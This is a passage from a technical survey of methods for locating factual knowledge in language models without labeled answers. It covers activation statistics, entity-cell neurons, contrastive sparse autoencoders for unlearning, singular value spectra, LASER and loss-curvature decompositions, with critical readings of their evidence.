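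A search for facts could easily pick out the layers that create massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that one or two early layers write these values into the residual stream, mainly through their MLPs. The values persist until a few late layers cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the spike starts when a single number in the input to the responsible MLP becomes extreme enough. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector becomes highly consistent across inputs where the massive activations appear, so it can hardly carry one particular fact.

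In Qwen3-8B, the layer 7 MLP writes the massive activations. The base model's causal trace, described earlier, peaked at layer 8. A rule that chose the layer with the largest MLP output would therefore seem to agree with causal tracing, but it would choose that layer because of a value at the start of the text, not anything about the subject.

Measuring energy only at the last token of the subject avoids most, but not all, of this problem. Some models also produce massive activations at words such as "of" and "and". If a prompt begins with a one-token subject and has no special starting marker, the subject is the first token.

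### Ranking neurons with and without the answer

The most direct test of activation energy on factual recall examines individual neurons. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared several scores on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. They used 1,350 questions for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each question, they selected the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores, set their weights to zero, and measured the probability of the right answer. A good score should select neurons whose removal lowers that probability.

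| Score used to select ten neurons | Uses the answer? | Probability of answer, GPT2-large | Probability of answer, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | – | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Length of output vector | No | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation | No | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Activation × length | No | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| 1 / rank of the answer among tokens the neuron promotes | Yes | 5.8% | 18.1% |
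| Activation × 1 / rank | Yes | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Gain in the answer's log probability | Yes | 3.4% | 9.2% |

The last score is log p(answer | x + v) − log p(answer | x), where x is the residual stream before the neuron adds its output v. Both probabilities come from the logit lens.

None of the three scores that work without the answer found neurons the answer depended on. Removing the most active neurons even made the right answer slightly more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing answers. Activation size was useful only once they knew which neurons favored the right token. Multiplying the rank score by activation then lowered the right answer's probability in Llama-7B from 18.1% to 13.0%.

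The test favors the winning score, which selects neurons by the same measure used to judge them, the answer's probability. The test also covers only part of recall, because it applies the scores at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Llama-7B, the winning score picked neurons from layers 17 to 31. Energy could still be informative at the subject's last token, where the early MLP layers add information about the subject. Yu and Ananiadou found that earlier neurons matter. Removing 1,000 neurons that help activate the later ones cut the answer's probability by about 95%, while removing 1,000 random neurons cut it by about 1%. But they identified these neurons by working backward from the ones that favored the answer, so this result doesn't show that energy works as an unsupervised score.

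More recent work reaches a similar conclusion on tasks other than recalling facts. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) studies models that process images and text. It argues that ranking neurons by activation produces many false positives, because a very active neuron may serve several unrelated purposes, suppress an output, or write information that attention later ignores. The paper's method instead compares what each neuron writes with the correct output.

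Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found that low average activation did not identify parts of LLaMA-3.1-8B that were safe to remove. They scored the individual outputs of the attention and MLP matrices by average activation, then disabled the 30% with the lowest scores. Perplexity on ordinary text reached about 140,000, compared with 98 when they chose the outputs by integrated gradients, which use the correct next token.

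Yet the activation ranking was extremely stable. Scores from 8 text samples had a rank correlation of 0.994 with scores from 128, higher than the 0.965 for integrated gradients. A researcher who repeated the measurement on new text would get almost the same ranking, but that wouldn't show the ranking was right. Massive activations, for example, hardly change from one text to the next, so they produce very stable scores whatever their role in the model.

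## Activation variance and consistency across prompts

Massive activations have enormous energy but hardly change from one text to the next, so ranking components by variance instead of energy screens them out. Many of the remaining components have nothing to do with facts, because activations also vary with punctuation, sentence structure and topic. To pick out the neurons that track a particular subject, a researcher also needs to know which prompts are about the same subject.

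### Splitting the variance

Let a be a neuron's activation and m its mean over a set of prompts. Expanding the square in the definition of variance gives

Var(a) = mean of (a − m)² = (mean of a²) − m²

and therefore

mean energy = m² + Var(a)

Now suppose the prompts cover several subjects, with the same number of prompts for each. The variance splits again:

Var(a) = variance of the subject means + average variance within a subject

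The between-subject part measures how much the neuron's average activation varies across subjects, and the within-subject part measures how much its activation varies among prompts about the same subject. The cross term is zero because deviations from a subject's own mean average to zero.

An invented dataset places each of ten subjects in the same ten sentence templates, one of which has a comma just before the subject's name. Three neurons fire at 10 on some of these 100 prompts and at 0 on the rest.

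| Neuron fires on | Mean energy | Variance | Between subjects | Within subjects | Between-subject share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comma prompt, for every subject | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Only the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location | 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 9% |

The comma neuron and the Eiffel Tower neuron have the same energy and the same variance, so neither statistic distinguishes them. The between-subject share separates them completely, but it does not measure selectivity. A neuron that fired for five of the ten subjects because those five were buildings would also score 100%.

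The third neuron is the most closely tied to a single fact, but it scores only 9%, which is also what chance would produce. If a neuron's activation is unrelated to the subject, the subject's expected share of the variance is (S − 1)/(N − 1) for S subjects and N prompts, which is 9/99 here. To find a neuron tied to a single fact, a researcher would have to split the variance by relation as well as by subject and look for activity specific to one combination of the two. That requires several wordings of every fact.

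The chance level also depends heavily on the number of prompts per subject. With 200 subjects and two prompts each, it is 199/399, or about 50%.

### Entity cells

The entity-cell study by Yona and colleagues is the most thorough test of this idea so far. For every MLP neuron, they recorded the activation at the last token of a subject's name and standardized it to z, using the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

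score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

calculated over prompts about one subject. The numerator is large if the subject moves the neuron far from its usual activation, and the denominator is small if the neuron fires consistently whatever the prompt asks about. The score therefore rewards the same pattern as the between-subject share, but it also favors strong firing, since doubling every z doubles it.

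They applied the ranking to 200 popular subjects from the question dataset PopQA in seven models, and called the top-ranked neuron for each subject its entity cell. The subjects were 82 places, 48 people, 6 organizations and 64 others, many of them film titles. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the entity cells were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the cells for "Power" (layer 22) and "Saw" (layer 27), which are also ordinary English words.

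Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture does not force this result, because the ranking covers all 28 layers, but the score may still favor early layers. The prompts about a subject differ only in the words before the name, and those words can affect activations at the name's position only through attention. In the first few layers, there have been few attention steps to mix them in, so activations there should vary less between prompts regardless of where the model stores its facts.

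Two prompts per subject is also very few. If a neuron's two z values are 2.00 and 2.01, their standard deviation is 0.005 and the score is about 800. A neuron with values of 20 and 24 scores only 242, although it responds about ten times as strongly. Qwen2.5-7B has more than 500,000 MLP neurons, so some are likely to have two nearly equal values by chance.

Near-coincidences don't seem to dominate the ranking, however. The model and its instruction-tuned version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 subjects, and a near-coincidence would be unlikely to survive the change in weights. The top neuron also stayed the same across most misspellings of "Barack Obama", between "FBI" and its expanded form, and across several scripts for "Paris".

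### Suppressing and activating a cell

To test whether recall depends on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors down to −3. Their case study was the selective loss of facts about Obama described earlier. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed automated checks, mainly that suppressing the cell caused a substantial loss for the matching subject without breaking the model. One check required the cell to be in an early layer, so the pass rate is not independent evidence that early layers matter.

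They also tried the reverse, activating a neuron when the subject's name was absent. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the internal vector at X to an average over many subjects, then set one neuron to a value based on its activation for Obama. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. With the real name in place, the model succeeded on 109 of 262 questions, and they used only those 109 in the test.

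Activating the subject's own neuron produced a correct answer to 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% for either the average vector alone or another subject's neuron. Activating several neurons instead of one hardly helped, raising the number of subjects that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

The 63.3% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each subject, some as high as 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. But if a wrong cell had a 1.8% chance at each strength, nine attempts would raise that chance to 16% at most, so this can't explain most of the gap.

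These are strong results for a ranking that uses no answers, but they don't show that the cells store facts. A cell's output vector is the same whether the question is about Obama's spouse or his birthplace, so other parts of the model must select the answer, and they may also supply it. Yona and colleagues interpret the cells as access points, which put the model in a state where it can retrieve facts stored elsewhere.

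Some cells may respond to the last word of a name rather than to the subject it refers to. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", and "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid". Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the activation at the end of the name. The Madrid neuron passed the suppression checks for both the city and the football club. Testing it against an unrelated control such as Trump would not reveal the overlap.

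### Other model families

The ranking returns a top neuron for every subject in every model, but the interventions confirmed far fewer of these neurons in models other than Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, a subject counts as restored if activating its cells brought back at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly outperformed both controls.

| Model | Subjects passing suppression checks, out of 200 | Of these, restored by activation |
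|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four models from other families, the top neurons were spread over more layers and tended to be deeper. Different forms of a name led to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. OLMo had the best activation results of the four, but suppressing its neurons also harmed recall for the control subject.

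Even the closely related Qwen3-8B gave weaker results. Its cells were again in early layers, but only 42 subjects passed a stricter filter that also required the model to answer the questions correctly. The Obama and Trump test was noisy, so the researchers showed a London and Paris test instead. Because they chose it for its cleaner separation, it is weak evidence about the typical cell.

The difference between models is a good reason not to treat consistency as evidence of a causal role. The same statistic produced 200 candidates in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and only the interventions showed that the ranking usually found something important in one model and usually did not in the other. The method also requires prompts grouped by subject, so an auditor doesn't need to know the answers but does need to know which people or places to ask about.

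### Why the largest directions can miss a fact

Researchers often search for directions in activation space instead of single neurons. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the most variance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Neither method needs labeled answers, but both prioritize whatever varies most.

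Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain the problem with a simple model. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components with average energies E₁, E₂ and so on, and a method captures a fraction Cⱼ of each. The error it tries to minimize is

reconstruction error = Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

Suppose general language has an energy of 1,000 and one author's facts have an energy of 3. Capturing one more percentage point of the language lowers the error by 10, while capturing the facts completely lowers it by only 3. Training therefore only weakly favors giving the facts their own feature, however important they are for answering a question.

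To estimate the gap in a real model, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on TOFU's fictitious authors and recorded the residual stream four layers from the end. They ran PCA on the activations for background text (Wikipedia passages and material about authors the model should remember), and the top three directions had a total variance of 3,787,695. They then removed those directions from the activations for the authors the model should forget and ran PCA on what remained. The top three directions now had a total variance of 11,517, about 329 times less.

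Part of this gap arises because the comparison sets the largest directions against what is left after removing them. Zehavi and colleagues report that a random split of the same data gives a far smaller gap, which partly answers this objection. The remainder is also an imperfect measure of facts, because it can still contain ordinary language from outside the three removed directions, and removing those directions may have taken out some information about the authors along with the background. Massive activations could account for some of the background figure. The factor of 329 supports the argument that facts are small compared with the background, but the energy of a fact could be well above or below what that factor implies.

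To test the practical consequence in unlearning experiments, the researchers built SCALPEL, a sparse autoencoder with an additional contrastive objective. They reworded the material about each author using 16 templates and by translating it into other languages and back. The objective rewarded features that stayed similar across one author's texts and differed from those for background text. This is close to rewarding a high between-subject share, and it again requires texts grouped by subject.

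For each author, the researchers selected features by the ratio of their average strength on that author's texts to their average strength on background text, then subtracted those features from the residual stream. The next table shows each method's best margin during tuning. The margin is the average probability of right answers on retained and held-out questions, minus the probability of right answers on questions about the forgotten authors.

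| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 0.020 | about 0 | 0.020 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive sparse autoencoder | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU (changes the weights) | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Non-negative matrix factorization, an older method that splits activations into additive parts, is also optimized only for reconstruction. All the feature-based methods used the same layer and selection rule, so the difference between the standard and contrastive autoencoders comes mostly from how they learned their features. In the final comparison, over five training runs, the standard autoencoder and the factorization again damaged the model's other abilities much more while suppressing the target.

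The selection ratio was a less reliable guide. In Qwen, the average ratio for the top five features was 1.9 with the standard autoencoder, 4.0 with the simpler contrastive one and 24.5 with SCALPEL. Yet the last two had almost the same margin, so making the features six times more selective brought no measurable benefit.

Zehavi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance and do not claim it is the best one. SCALPEL also filters activations each time the model runs instead of changing the weights. The experiments therefore support using contrast to find subject-specific activity, but they do not locate the weights that produce it.

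### Whether neurons are sensible units

Ranking individual neurons makes sense only if each neuron has a coherent function. If a neuron associated with a person also fired on computer code, a score based on prompts about people would not reveal it, and suppressing the neuron could cause damage that no one tested for.

For years, many researchers expected this kind of mixing. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely as a way to separate these combinations.

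Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Because positive and negative activations add opposite vectors, Cammarata counts them as separate "poles" of a neuron. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons growing into neighboring concepts. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

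These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for Trump, for example, also responds weakly to people and objects associated with him. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review.

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that mixed meanings.

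Even if only a small share of a model's neurons are important, they can still number in the hundreds of thousands. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Cammarata's 90% figure concerns what each neuron does rather than how many the model needs, so these results don't refute it, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it.

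Researchers studying specific tasks have found smaller groups of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, which is about as few as with sparse autoencoder features. But the researchers selected the neurons by their effect on the scores of the right and wrong verbs, so the result doesn't carry over to a ranking that uses no answers.

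*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives the result most directly relevant to facts. It examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron fires on unrelated subjects but adds the same thing to the output in both cases.

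A consistency score would probably miss the John neuron, or assign it to whichever of the two subjects the researcher happened to include, even though it contributes to the right answer for both. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron can therefore be a sensible unit to study, but a single neuron seldom holds a whole fact, so it would be better to rank sets of neurons for localization.

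## Singular value spectra of the weights

Unlike activation statistics, a singular value spectrum can be computed without running text through the model. It depends only on a weight matrix, so it provides even less information for locating a particular fact.

### What the spectrum leaves out

Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits it into a sum of simple terms:

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

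The input directions vᵢ (the columns of V) are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions uᵢ (the columns of U). The singular values σᵢ are nonnegative and listed in decreasing order. Each term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ takes the input's component along vᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and adds that multiple of uᵢ to the output. A term therefore resembles a stored association, with vᵢ as the key and uᵢ as the value.

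The spectrum of a weight matrix includes its singular values but not its singular vectors. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and u₁ and u₂ are the output directions for "Paris" and "Rome". The matrix 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 2u₂v₂ᵀ stores both locations correctly. The matrix 3u₂v₁ᵀ + 2u₁v₂ᵀ swaps the two locations, but its singular values are also 3 and 2. In general, rotating U or V changes what a matrix stores without changing its spectrum.

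Facts also don't have to line up with singular directions. Singular directions must be at right angles, but two landmarks probably have similar keys. Suppose the matrix is u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ, where k₁ is the Eiffel Tower's key, u₁ is the output direction for "Paris", and u₂ is the one for "Rome". If the keys have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The larger one belongs to the output direction u₁ + u₂, which raises both cities, and the smaller one to u₁ − u₂, which separates them. The full matrix maps the Eiffel Tower's key to 1 unit of "Paris" and 0.5 of "Rome". Without the smaller singular component, it produces 0.75 of each, so the output no longer distinguishes the two cities.

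Researchers often summarize a spectrum by its *effective rank*. They divide each singular value by the sum of the singular values to get shares pᵢ, then compute exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Others apply the same entropy formula to activations. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9, although the ordinary rank is 3. A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate the matrix, but it doesn't show what those directions do.

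### The random baseline and its detection limit

Before training, a weight matrix consists of random numbers. Random matrix theory predicts that the singular values of a large matrix of this kind follow the *Marchenko–Pastur distribution*. If the matrix has n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/n, the singular values lie between

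1 − √(m/n) and 1 + √(m/n)

Singular values outside this range are evidence that training changed the matrix. The range is 0 to 2 for a square matrix and 0.5 to 1.5 for an MLP matrix with four times as many neurons as residual-stream dimensions. Because singular values cannot be negative, an unusually small value cannot fall outside the range for a square matrix, but a value of 0.3 would for the MLP matrix.

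A value inside the range does not show that training left nothing there. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, treat a trained matrix as a signal plus random noise and use an earlier theorem to relate the two. Suppose the noise is a large square matrix with entries of variance 1/n, and training adds a single association θuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. The theorem then gives

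largest singular value ≈ 2 if θ ≤ 1

largest singular value ≈ θ + 1/θ if θ > 1

An association of strength 0.8 produces no outlier, while one of strength 1.5 produces an outlier at 1.5 + 0.67, or about 2.17. The outlier's singular vector only partly matches the planted direction. The squared cosine between them is 1 − 1/θ², where θ is the association's strength. For a strength of 1.5 this is 0.56, so noise accounts for the other 44% of the vector's squared length. In simulations with stronger signals, Nishikawa and colleagues found that the theorem's prediction of this match was accurate to about 0.001 for matrices as small as 100 by 200.

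The association that leaves no outlier can still work well. When n = 4,096 and the matrix receives the input v, the noise produces an output of length about 1, spread over 4,096 directions, so its component along u is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. The association adds 0.8 along u, 50 times as much. A later layer that reads direction u could easily recover the fact, even though the spectrum looks like pure noise.

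The theorem covers one or a few associations, but a real MLP layer may hold thousands. These could widen the whole distribution of singular values instead of producing outliers. Researchers usually estimate the noise level from the trained matrix itself, so they might mistake some of this widening for a higher noise level.

### Memorized labels in image classifiers

In an early study of trained networks, *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) examined image classifiers ranging from small networks trained to sort photographs into ten classes to the AlexNet and VGG models. After training, most singular values still behaved like those of a random matrix, and only some of the largest stood out. The entries of a random matrix's singular vectors look like draws from a bell curve, and in the trained networks only the vectors belonging to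 large singular values clearly departed from this pattern. Thamm and colleagues inferred that the learned information lay in these large singular values and their vectors.

They also described a case in which the test must fail. If one network learns to perfectly imitate another whose weights are random, its own weights will look random too, even though they contain everything it has learned. They warned that a network whose weights look random may still have learned something.

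A follow-up experiment came closer to testing stored facts. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), the same three researchers shuffled the labels of some training images. A network can learn to label a photograph of a ship "frog" only by memorizing that label. The researchers then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy on the training images.

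In one convolutional layer of a network trained on correct labels, accuracy held until about 90% of the singular values had been removed. When all the labels were shuffled, accuracy dropped sharply after about 30% had been removed. The memorized labels evidently depended on intermediate singular values, whose singular vectors had looked random.

This result suggests that looking for departures from randomness could miss facts. The general rule lay where the test found structure, and the arbitrary pairings lay largely where it found noise. The Eiffel Tower's location is also an arbitrary pairing, since a model cannot work it out from general principles. The analogy is loose, though, because a famous fact appears in many sentences and is connected to other facts, while each shuffled label belonged to one image.

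### Small singular values in transformers

The picture of a few large, informative singular values is incomplete for transformers. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the random prediction. The attention query matrices had many large outliers, and several MLP matrices had outliers both above and below the random range. The attention-output matrices, which write the result of attention into the residual stream, stayed closest to random.

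The researchers then computed the principal directions of each matrix's input activations on ordinary text. The input directions of singular values outside the random range tended to line up with these principal directions, while those of singular values inside the range mostly did not. In Pythia, the input directions of the large singular values had begun to align after 1,000 training steps, while those of the small ones in the MLP matrices aligned much later.

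To test whether the outliers mattered, the researchers sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given type. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage to the model's predictions. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a group from the middle, so a compression method that discards the smallest values would remove something the model uses.

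Small singular values seemed even more important after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a given passage. Removing the smallest tenth of the values after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, while removing them before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the normal variation between runs. According to the abstract of the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning.

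The researchers conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values. However, the two procedures also differ in that only a model fine-tuned after the removal has a chance to repair the damage. The comparison therefore cannot separate how much a component matters from how easily training can replace it.

Another experiment in the study shows that a drop in accuracy after removing singular values does not prove that they held learned content. The researchers trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, then removed singular values amounting to 80% of the total from those two layers. Accuracy fell from 46% to the level of guessing, because the later layers had come to depend on the details of the random transformation. In a normally trained network, the same removal lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%.

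None of these experiments measured whether a model could recall a fact. Training also shapes weights to handle grammar, punctuation and topic, and any of these can produce an outlier. The attention-output matrices looked most like noise, so a search guided by departures from randomness would have given them low priority. Yet some attention heads store pairings of subject and answer, and Xie and colleagues found traces of old answers in matrices of this type in a close relative of the Llama model tested here.

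### LASER and the answers it improved

Removing the smaller singular components of a weight matrix can make a model's factual answers more accurate. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, which replaces one weight matrix with a version that keeps only its largest singular components, without further training. On CounterFact, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0% when LASER kept about 1% of the components in one matrix of the last MLP layer. The gains were smaller in Llama 2 (from 35.6% to 37.6%) and RoBERTa (from 17.3% to 19.3%). GPT-J improved most on facts that appeared rarely in its training data.

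Before Sharma and colleagues removed the small components, GPT-J often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small components instead, the model produced common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's native language. They suggest that the components promote conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word, and that removing the small ones lets the model answer correctly.

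The large components of that matrix may hold the fact and the small ones noise. But the results are also consistent with the matrix holding no facts. Earlier layers may already have put "Paris" into the residual stream, and the last layer may have been promoting "the" over it. Sharma and colleagues found that removing a layer could work better than leaving it intact, though not as well as keeping its largest components, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from stopping interference.

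Some of the gain may come from the form of the answer. CounterFact prompts are unfinished sentences, and "the" is often a reasonable next word, but only the expected answer counts as correct.

Other results in the same study suggest that LASER is not specific to facts, or even to singular values:

- The accuracy of GPT-J in identifying a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, although the biography itself supplies the evidence.
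- On HotPotQA, whose questions the model had to answer from memory, GPT-J's accuracy hardly moved (19.6% before and 19.5% after). On questions drawn from Wikidata, it rose from 51.8% to 65.9%.
- Setting the smallest individual weights of late MLP matrices to zero, without any SVD, improved CounterFact accuracy in a similar way.

LASER relies on labeled data, so it is also not an unsupervised heuristic. For each model and task, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of matrix, layer and rank on a fifth of the labeled questions and kept the best one. The best layer differed between tasks. They also computed the effective rank of GPT-J's MLP matrices and found it much higher than the rank at which LASER worked best, so effective rank would not have predicted how much to remove.

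*Small Singular Values Matter* partly explains the conflicting reports about small singular values. Its BERT results suggest that these values matter after fine-tuning, while Sharma and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them for the task. The paper also speculates that training a model to behave well stores its effects in small singular values and harms some abilities, so removing those values would restore the abilities. This cannot explain the largest gain on CounterFact, which was for GPT-J, a model that had not gone through such training.

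### Collapse under repeated edits

After thousands of successive knowledge edits, a model often loses its general abilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute this to damage to the dominant singular directions. They define these directions by "energy", which they calculate as the sum of the singular values, not the sum of their squares.

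In one experiment, LLaMA3-8B received 2,000 edits with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, were stable at first, fell quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, the dominant singular vectors of the edited matrix rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original directions.

However, the similarity between the original and edited dominant components dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds. The rotation could therefore be partly a symptom of large accumulated edits.

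To get causal evidence, Zhang and colleagues added random noise of fixed total size to different parts of the unedited model's spectrum. Noise in the dominant input directions damaged GLUE scores badly, while noise in the weakest directions had little effect. But they divided the spectrum into groups with equal sums of singular values, so the dominant groups contained fewer directions. If one group has 100 directions and another has 1,000, the same total noise is about 3.2 times as strong along each direction in the smaller group, which could explain some of the difference in damage.

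Their remedy, REVIVE, is more informative about where a fact can be stored. It removes every part of an editor's proposed weight change that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction, so the remaining change acts only on the weaker directions. After 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B on ZSRE, MEMIT with REVIVE still succeeded on 83.45% of the edited prompts, whereas MEMIT alone deteriorated rapidly.

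These edits put new facts into the network without using the directions that dominated the original spectrum. A search restricted to those directions would have missed the new facts, unless the edits were strong enough to become dominant themselves. A direction therefore doesn't have to be dominant to hold a fact the model can use. The editor chose where to put these facts, though, and ordinary training may put facts elsewhere.

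### Decoding weights into words

A researcher can also interpret the directions that the spectrum leaves out. In 2024, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues proposed a static method that translates weight vectors into tokens and looks for vectors whose tokens match a set of topic words. A neuron's output vector has the same dimensions as the residual stream, so the unembedding matrix can convert it into a score for every token. A search for "Paris", "Seine" and "Louvre" would return neurons that promote such words. The method runs no text through the model, but the researcher must already know what to look for, which an auditor may not.

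The search finds what a neuron promotes but doesn't show what activates it. A neuron that promotes "Paris" might respond to the Eiffel Tower, to fashion houses, or to any mention of France. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that early layers are even harder to interpret this way, because their output resembles an answer only after later layers transform it.

Static decoding locates weights without removing them, but Yu and Ananiadou's ablations suggest what removing them would do. One of their scores uses the answer's rank among the tokens a neuron promotes, which amounts to static decoding with the answer as the topic word. Removing the neurons this score selected lowered the answer's probability, but by much less than removing neurons selected by scores that also used activations.

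A weight's strength cannot supply this missing information. Anthropic researchers measured how virtual weights, the effective connections between components in different layers, affected a transformer's training loss. They found helpful and harmful virtual weights at every magnitude. A researcher who examines only the strongest weights can therefore overlook important circuits and be misled by connections that never matter on real text.

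### Sorting weights by loss curvature

The most direct test of a weight decomposition on factual recall uses the curvature of the loss instead of singular values. Curvature measures how fast the model's errors grow as its weights move in a given direction. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for each weight matrix from about 20 million tokens of ordinary text.

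1. Record the activations a entering the matrix and the gradients g at its output. To compute the gradients, sample the next token from the model's own predictions, so that no correct answers are necessary.
2. Average aaᵀ over the text to get a matrix A, and ggᵀ to get a matrix G. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ.
3. Write the weight matrix as a sum of terms uᵢvⱼᵀ. The estimated curvature of each term is λᵢμⱼ.
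4. Keep the terms with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

For example, if the eigenvalues of G are 4 and 1 and those of A are 3 and 1, the four terms have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total of 20 means keeping only the first term.

Previous research had linked memorization to high curvature, but directions that serve a few memorized passages rank at the bottom, below directions that many texts share, because curvature is averaged over all texts. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.01, while one with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1.

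Merullo and colleagues applied this to MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2-7B, keeping 60% of the curvature. The next table shows accuracy before and after. For the passages and quotations, accuracy is the share that the model completed word for word.

| Task | Before | After | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorized historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
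| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA, with a relevant text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

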